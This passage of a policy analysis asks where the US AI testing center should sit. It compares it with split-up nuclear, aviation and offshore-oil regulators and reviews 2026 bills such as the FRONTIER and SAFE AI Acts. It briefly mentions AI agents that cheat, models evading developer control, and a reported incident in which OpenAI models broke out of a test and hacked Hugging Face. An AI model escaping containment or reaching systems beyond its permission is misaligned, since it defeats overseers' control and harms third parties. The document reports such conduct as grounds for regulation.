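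Goals that support each other cause much less trouble. The theory therefore predicts that a center devoted to American industry will keep testing for jailbreaks, because developers want to know about them, but will do less on dangers whose discovery would delay a release, especially if success means that nothing happens. This prediction fits the center's official task list, which leaves out loss of control, better than it fits the center's research on agents that cheat. A center can neglect these dangers without anyone suppressing a finding, so the lack of known cases of suppression is only weak evidence against the theory.

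Congress can respond by moving the neglected duty to another agency, or by leaving it in place and giving a second agency a veto or just a right to be heard. Moving the duty turns a conflict inside one agency into a conflict between two, which the White House or Congress then has to settle.

J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman studied the milder remedy in *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses hydroelectric dams and had long put power generation ahead of fish. In 1986 Congress told it to give environmental values equal consideration, and to accept the recommendations of fish and wildlife agencies or publish its reasons for refusing. DeShazo and Freeman found that the commission took environmental protection more seriously afterward.

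Congress could keep the center in NIST and require any official who restricts or clears a frontier model to respond in writing to the center's findings. If that rule had been in place in June 2026, the official's response would have shown whether the center's tests supported the export controls on Anthropic.

### Atomic energy

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to license its reactors. A decade later, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated the commission's 1957 estimate of the worst possible reactor accident. The new work suggested as many as 45,000 deaths, up from 3,400, and the commission kept it from the public until 1973. The commission had also played down its own experts' doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work, which some of them voiced in hearings that began in 1972.

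The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and another new agency took over research and development. Congress also wanted a single agency for energy research after the oil embargo, so safety was not its only reason.

The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, four years after the split took effect. The presidential commission that investigated it, under John Kemeny, found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the new regulator. Many of the regulator's staff and rules had come from the old agency. American reactors became safer over the following decades, but the accident itself prompted better operator training, new equipment and an industry-run safety institute. The split may have made it easier for regulators to demand some of these changes, but it is hard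 to credit the split with much of the improvement.

A separate safety agency can also gain a second aim later. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement to say that its regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to encourage civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire began in a cargo hold that had no smoke detectors or extinguishing system. The National Transportation Safety Board had recommended such equipment after a cargo fire in 1988, but the FAA had decided the cost outweighed the benefit.

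Congress removed the duty to promote aviation that October by changing a few words. The agency had been told to encourage "civil aeronautics and air commerce", and now it was told to encourage civil aeronautics and the "safety of air commerce". House and Senate negotiators wrote that they wanted to address a public perception of conflict and did not mean to require any change in the agency's organization or functions.

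Between 1998 and 2008, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 percent, as estimated by a joint team of government and industry experts. The team's work in those years, studying accident data and agreeing on voluntary improvements, is a likelier cause than a few words in the statute. The FAA also required detectors and extinguishers in cargo holds in 1998, but the ValuJet crash would have been reason enough to require them.

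Losing its duty to promote aviation did not stop the FAA from deferring to Boeing. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A 2020 House Transportation Committee report described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees for much of the certification work because they knew the aircraft best. The center depends on AI developers for similar reasons, and would still depend on them if its purposes changed.

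### Offshore oil

The Minerals Management Service, which Interior Secretary James Watt created by order in 1982, fits Biber's theory best of the three agencies. It sold offshore leases, collected royalties and inspected the rigs. The leases and royalties were among the federal government's largest sources of non-tax revenue, so the agency's managers had a large, easily counted output to weigh against the risk of rare disasters.

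In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the Minerals Management Service broken up. By October 2011, one office collected revenue, one bureau handled leasing, and another enforced safety and environmental rules. The presidential commission on the spill wanted to go further and create a safety agency within the department, led by a director with a fixed term, but Congress did not enact the proposal.

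The results were mixed. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the safety bureau still relied on investigation policies from before the disaster. The bureau wrote stricter rules for controlling wells that year and relaxed some of them in 2019, under a new president. No spill of similar size has followed in American waters, but such spills were also very rare before 2010.

### Where the comparison fails

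All three agencies were regulators that could deny a license, ground an airline or shut down a rig, so one that favored industry could approve something unsafe. NIST has no power to approve anything. The closest the center could come to that failure is to keep quiet about a finding, as the Atomic Energy Commission did about the Brookhaven estimate, which it could do without regulatory power.

Splitting those agencies also transferred existing powers to new agencies. After 1974, nuclear inspectors could still refuse a license, and they no longer shared an agency with people promoting reactors. If Congress moved the center without giving it new powers, its staff would still depend on developers to cooperate voluntarily and on other officials to listen.

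If Congress gave the Commerce Department power over AI models, the Secretary of Commerce would both promote American technology abroad and decide whether to stop an American model. That dual role would be much closer to the Atomic Energy Commission's position than anything in the NIST Act is.

Commerce has made a similar split before. Until 1987 the same part of the department promoted American exports and enforced controls on them. After Congress created a separate under secretary for the controls, the department moved that work into a new bureau, now the Bureau of Industry and Security. The restrictions on Anthropic show that a separate bureau in Commerce can act against a leading exporter. But the Secretary himself signed that letter, so the episode is little evidence of what the bureau would do against a Secretary's wishes.

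### The center as a separate office in Commerce

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have the Secretary of Commerce, not NIST, establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and appoint its director. The director would "collaborate with" NIST's laboratories, which suggests that the center would be separate from NIST. The optional study in H.R. 9363 would cover much the same move.

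The draft would move the center out of NIST but still have it promote competitiveness. It gives the center five purposes. The first is to "ensure continued leadership" by the United States in AI research, development, evaluation, robustness and interpretability, and the second is to speed up secure innovation and adoption. Measuring and mitigating national security risks comes fourth. H.R. 9363, which would keep the center in NIST, puts measuring risk first and leadership third. The order has no legal force in either text, but the draft's section on the center has more promotional language than H.R. 9363's.

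In other respects the draft would support safety work better. It defines interpretability to include finding the causes of "deceptive, or unintended model behavior", so research on loss of control would have a clearer basis than in H.R. 9363. A model that evades its developer's control also counts as a catastrophic risk if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Developers would have to submit to outside audits, and the center would analyze the reports, so it would no longer depend entirely on what companies volunteered.

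The draft would provide $100 million a year for three years, and the center could pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The funding and higher pay would do more to keep the center's staff than where it sits in the government. By leaving NIST, the center would still lose, among other things, laboratories that share its managers and a scientific reputation more than a century old. It might also have to sign its existing agreements with developers again.

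A center outside NIST would be free of NIST's industry-dominated visiting committee and of the laboratory plan that documents competitiveness benefits. But it would also lose some oversight. The NIST director's duty to keep Congress informed would not cover it, and it would no longer have the visiting committee, which defended Astin in 1953. Anyone who wants to move the center should copy the reporting duty into its new law and give it an outside scientific board.

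Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state AI laws. That concern mattered more to his judgment than where the center was housed.

### An Under Secretary for AI Security

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which leaves out the center. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, receive incident reports and license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would assess the largest developers. These organizations would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry.

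Five senators had already proposed a separate under secretary in December 2024, MeriTalk reported. Their bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in Commerce, led by an under secretary whom the White House would nominate. The office would have guarded against extreme national security risks.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists nine sections, none of which is a statement of purposes, so the Under Secretary would inherit neither NIST's aims nor the June draft's language on leadership. The sponsors still had U.S. leadership as an aim. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said the bill would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI".

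The bill takes account of AI's economic value through its safety standard. Assessors would judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Both benefits and risk depend on probability and size. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion (0.01 × $1 trillion), so by simple arithmetic the model passes, even if a cheap safeguard would halve the risk. An assessor could give more weight to deaths or very large losses, since the definition does not fix a method. Unlike the NIST Act, the bill would at least give officials a way to settle conflicts between economic benefit and safety. But it would allow a large risk if the benefits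 were large enough, even though the risk may fall on people who don't receive those benefits.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold the Under Secretary could raise but not lower. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing power to reach a given capability, so a model below the threshold could be dangerous. A later official who cared more about safety would have to ask Congress to lower it.

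The Secretary of Commerce would hold the strongest power, which is to suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 90 days after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could renew the order on a new finding. A preliminary order could last 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Trahan's office describes this power as the "exclusive means" by which any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If a Secretary did not want to stop an American company, no other federal official could act on the same grounds.

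That would give companies a strong reason to concentrate their lobbying on one department. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the fall would also effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Developers have other reasons to want a single decision-maker, such as predictability after the events of June, but the proposal shows that at least one of them would prefer that decision-maker to be Commerce.

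### An office in a definition

The FRONTIER Act creates an Under Secretary in one line of its definitions but provides no funding for the position, and none of the nine sections in the sponsors' summary establishes a staff. Unlike the Commerce Department's other under secretaries, this one would not need Senate confirmation. The new official would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations and would start without the center's testers.

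This objection matters because two offices in Commerce would deal with frontier models, and the one that knew how to test them would have no formal part in the other's decisions. That problem already existed in June 2026, and the bill would leave most of the testing to private assessors. The Secretary could lend the center's staff to the Under Secretary but would not have to.

Trahan's November revision, the closest thing to a reply, would give the regulator a Senate-confirmed head and the power to order a developer to correct problems. Senators could then question a nominee about publishing findings. Confirmation would not prevent a dismissal, and the president could fill a vacancy with an acting head, as he has at the center. Corrective orders would matter more from day to day, because an official could issue one without showing that a catastrophe was imminent.

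The bill has also lost some support because of the revision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte is not formally backing it, though Trahan is still talking to him. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force, whereas the July version would have overridden state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. The revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards.

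A move out of NIST would probably also change the committees in charge. H.R. 9925 went first to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Science Committee received only the parts within its jurisdiction, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Science Committee knows NIST and approved H.R. 9363 in a week. Energy and Commerce has more experience with regulators and the industries that oppose them. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. His request followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

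### Giving the center power over models

The SAFE AI Act would address the split between knowledge and authority more directly. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and said "no industry gets to police itself". In that announcement, the sponsors did not name the agency that would run the system.

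The December draft keeps the center's 2025 name and gives it major powers. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before their release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that were unacceptably dangerous. The center could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development, which would in effect let it ban AI research that runs without people.

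The SAFE draft would give the center more work on loss of control than any other current proposal. It would also probably preserve more expertise than a new office could, since the center already employs the testers. But it would completely change the center's relationship with developers. The case for voluntary access is partly that companies will show unfinished work to people who cannot punish them, and the SAFE draft would replace that trust with a right of entry. This would suit a small office better than it may seem, because an evaluator inside a company can see things that a cautious developer would not send to the center.

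The center would face new pressures in return. A testing office can make a mistake without holding up a product launch, but a regulator that slows a company worth over a trillion dollars will face pressure from its lawyers, investors and senators. The center's staff would need legal and enforcement skills that NIST has rarely needed. The Secretary would still have the department's mission to promote growth, and evaluators who work every day in a company's offices may come to share its outlook, as critics say happened at the FAA. Congress could require the center to rotate its evaluators and have them report findings to someone outside the department.

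The bill's timing is also a weakness, because although the emergency powers would start almost immediately, most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If a president signed the bill in early 2027, government evaluators might not be in place until the second half of 2028.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. As under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would rely on private verification organizations for much of its evidence. All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Their sponsors evidently either accept the department's growth mission or think the regulator's specific powers matter more.

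### Energy, Homeland Security, State and War

The strongest alternative outside Commerce is the Department of Energy. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed an evaluation program there in 2025. Developers whose systems crossed a computing threshold would have to take part before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department has supercomputers, classified laboratories and people who know how to build nuclear weapons, which testers need to judge whether a model's advice about such weapons is sound. It also already works with developers; in 2025 its nuclear security agency and Anthropic announced a classifier to detect dangerous nuclear conversations.

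The Department of Energy also has promotional aims. In 1977 it absorbed the research agency that had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional work. It now leads the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and has signed agreements with leading developers for it. A tester in the department would serve under the same Secretary as officials who need those companies' models and computers. The tension between testing and the department's other aims would come less from promoting exports than from being the companies' partner and customer, and it might be just as strong.

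Homeland Security would bring expertise in protecting infrastructure. A House bill from July 2026 would let the department order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Congress could grant this emergency power and leave the testers in NIST, because the power does not require a large research staff in the same department. However, it would conflict with the FRONTIER Act's rule that only Commerce may act on the gravest risks.

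The War Department knows the most about military uses of AI, but it also buys and deploys the models, so a finding that a model is unreliable could interfere with its operations. The State Department has fewer commercial or military interests, but it has no comparable testing laboratories, and its negotiating expertise would help mostly with agreements between governments.

Security agencies would probably also classify more of the results. Some details of dangerous capabilities should stay secret, and these agencies could give testers better threat intelligence, but buyers, foreign governments and independent researchers would learn less. If the center moved to escape commercial pressure and its findings were then classified, the public would be no better able to judge whether officials had acted on them. A law could reduce this risk by requiring an unclassified summary of every serious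 finding and a classified version for Congress.

An agency outside every department would not answer to a Secretary with other priorities, but it would still be subject to the president. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is such an agency, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision on removal protections weakens that kind of independence further. A new agency would also have to recruit testers, build secure computers and negotiate access to models while they kept improving, so for its first year or two it might protect the public less than the small center at NIST does now.
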